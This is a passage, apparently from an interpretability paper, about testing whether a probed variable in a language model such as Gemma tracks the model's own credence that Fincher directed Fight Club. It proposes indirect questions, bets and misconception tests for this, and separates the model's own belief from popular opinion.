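A further test would ask questions whose answers depend on the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club* but don't state it. A user might ask which films to include in a complete Fincher season, or which of two bets to take when one pays out only if Fincher directed *Fight Club* and the film came out in 1999. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition is a similar requirement for combinations of claims. A credence in the proposition should affect all these replies before the model has given an answer whose correctness it could estimate. The experiments on the line break in Gemma cannot meet this requirement, because the line break comes after the answer.

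The variable might still track popular opinion instead of the model's own credence, since representing what writers believe helps a model predict their text. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing common misconceptions. If the model reliably answers that a popular belief is false when asked for the facts, but the variable stays high, the variable represents popular opinion.
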